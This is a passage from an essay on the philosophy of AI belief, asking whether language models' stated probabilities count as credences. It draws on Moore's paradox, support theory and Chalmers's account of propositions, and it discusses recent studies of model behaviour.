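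Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation. For Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, they sampled five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases of each kind, then five stated probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If these probabilities reflect credences, then credences can differ between two conversations with the same model. An average over many conversations then describes the model's general tendency and may not match the credence in any of them.

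### Does "yes" express a belief?

Bridge principles count "Yes" towards a credence because people who assert something usually believe it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the speaker takes back in the second half of the sentence what they conveyed in the first.

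Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models recognise this. They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, sentences built from 200 claims such as "The side gate is closed". Each model judged whether it made sense for a speaker to say the claim followed by "but I don't believe that" (Moore's kind of sentence), "but that's okay" (an ordinary sentence) or "but it isn't" (a contradiction). Overall, the models accepted Moore's kind of sentence more often than the contradiction and less often than the ordinary sentence, which is also how people rank them.

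The models' answers also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so Robin isn't vouching for the worksheet sentence. This raised acceptance of Moore's sentence by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For the ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points.

Further tests suggested that the models had learned a rule about such sentences and weren't working out what Robin must believe. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in Robin's evidence, beliefs and purpose. They asked the models what Robin would say in each situation and, separately, which situations might have led Robin to say a given sentence. The two sets of answers often conflicted. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a claim is true but believes it is false. Many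 models predicted that Robin would simply deny the claim, yet treated this situation as a likely source of Moore's sentence. Such conflicts became more common when the models reasoned first. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning, though Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

The study is about how models judge Robin, so it can't show whether models believe their own assertions. But its worksheet example shows that a bridge principle assumes the model is vouching for the claim, as Robin normally would be. If it is, a "Yes" is evidence of belief. A base model that continues a quiz transcript with "Yes" seems closer to someone reading from a worksheet. A model that replies "Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but as an AI I don't have beliefs" has written a sentence like Moore's. If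 the second half is true, the first half didn't express a belief.

### People's numbers change with the description too

A model's probabilities change when a question is reworded, which Keeling and Street treat as evidence against bridge principles. But people's probability judgements also depend on how the possibilities are described, and we still credit people with credences.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory of human judgement around this fact in 1994. In their *support theory*, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

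$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Spelling out a description tends to increase its support. Suppose "Fincher directed it" has a support of 6 and "someone else directed it" has 2. The judged probability for Fincher is then 6/8, or 0.75. The alternative "Tarantino, Lynch, Nolan or someone else directed it" covers exactly the same possibilities as "someone else directed it", but its support might be 4, which would lower Fincher's probability to 6/10, or 0.60.

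The formula has the same form as Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence, which divides assent by the sum of assent and dissent. The resemblance doesn't show that people and models reach their numbers in the same way. But if human credences can depend on description like this, such dependence can't by itself show that models have no credences. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly hold that people aren't perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful.

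The best reply is that people give us other evidence of belief. Someone whose estimate for Fincher falls from 0.75 to 0.60 may also recommend *Fight Club* to a friend who loves Fincher's films, argue with anyone who credits Tarantino, and change their mind after seeing the credits. We already have reason to think this person has a belief, so we can treat the two numbers as imperfect measurements of it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we also share an evolutionary and cultural history with other people, which we don't share with models. For a model, a stable number was supposed to be part of the evidence that it has a belief at all, so instability weakens the case for belief more than it would for a person.

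This reply is weaker now that Smolin and Wilder have provided other evidence about models, at least for the strongest models and simple decisions. How much the numbers change with the wording also matters. If three wordings give 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, it is easy to regard the numbers as measurements of one belief. That is harder if they are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, especially if the model's choices change too.

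### When do two wordings state the same proposition?

Whether a model is at fault for giving two wordings different probabilities depends on what propositions are. If propositions are just sets of possible worlds, sentences true in the same worlds must get the same credence.

People can't fully meet this standard. Logical truths are true in every possible world, so on this view everyone should be certain of all of them, however complicated. Chalmers describes a rational person who gives a very complicated logical truth a credence of 0.5 and raises it to 0.9 after finding strong evidence. Defenders of the view usually treat it as an idealisation that real thinkers only approximate. If they allow this for people, they can't deny that models have credences just because models also fall short.

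Finer-grained views allow some of these differences. A model might give 0.99 to "Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" and 0.80 to "Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" because it hasn't fully connected the two names. On Chalmers's view, these are credences in different things, as with Tinasky and Hawkins, and the model could be entirely rational.

Chalmers's proposal gives a way to tell which differences are acceptable. The test is whether an ideal reasoner would accept a claim if given a complete description of a way the world might be, written without ordinary names, along with the reasoner's own place in it. If the letters signed "Wanda Tinasky" trace back to Thomas Pynchon in that description, the reasoner would reject "Tinasky is Hawkins" but still accept "Tinasky is Tinasky". The two claims can have different credences because the reasoner would accept one and reject the other in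 some scenarios.

"Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "It is true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" are true in exactly the same scenarios. So if a model gives 0.90 when asked the first as a question and 0.70 when asked the second, Chalmers's view doesn't justify the difference, unless the model treats "Is it true that" as evidence that the claim is doubtful.

A still finer view would excuse the difference between 0.90 and 0.70 by making sentences themselves the objects of credence. Chalmers considers this view coherent but a last resort. It has trouble accounting for thinkers who have no language. It also loses a useful explanation of why one claim should get a higher credence than another, namely that the first is true in every possibility where the second is true, and in others too. The 0.90 and the 0.70 could both be credences on this view, but each would be a credence in one sentence,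 so an evaluator would still have no number for the claim that Fincher directed the film.
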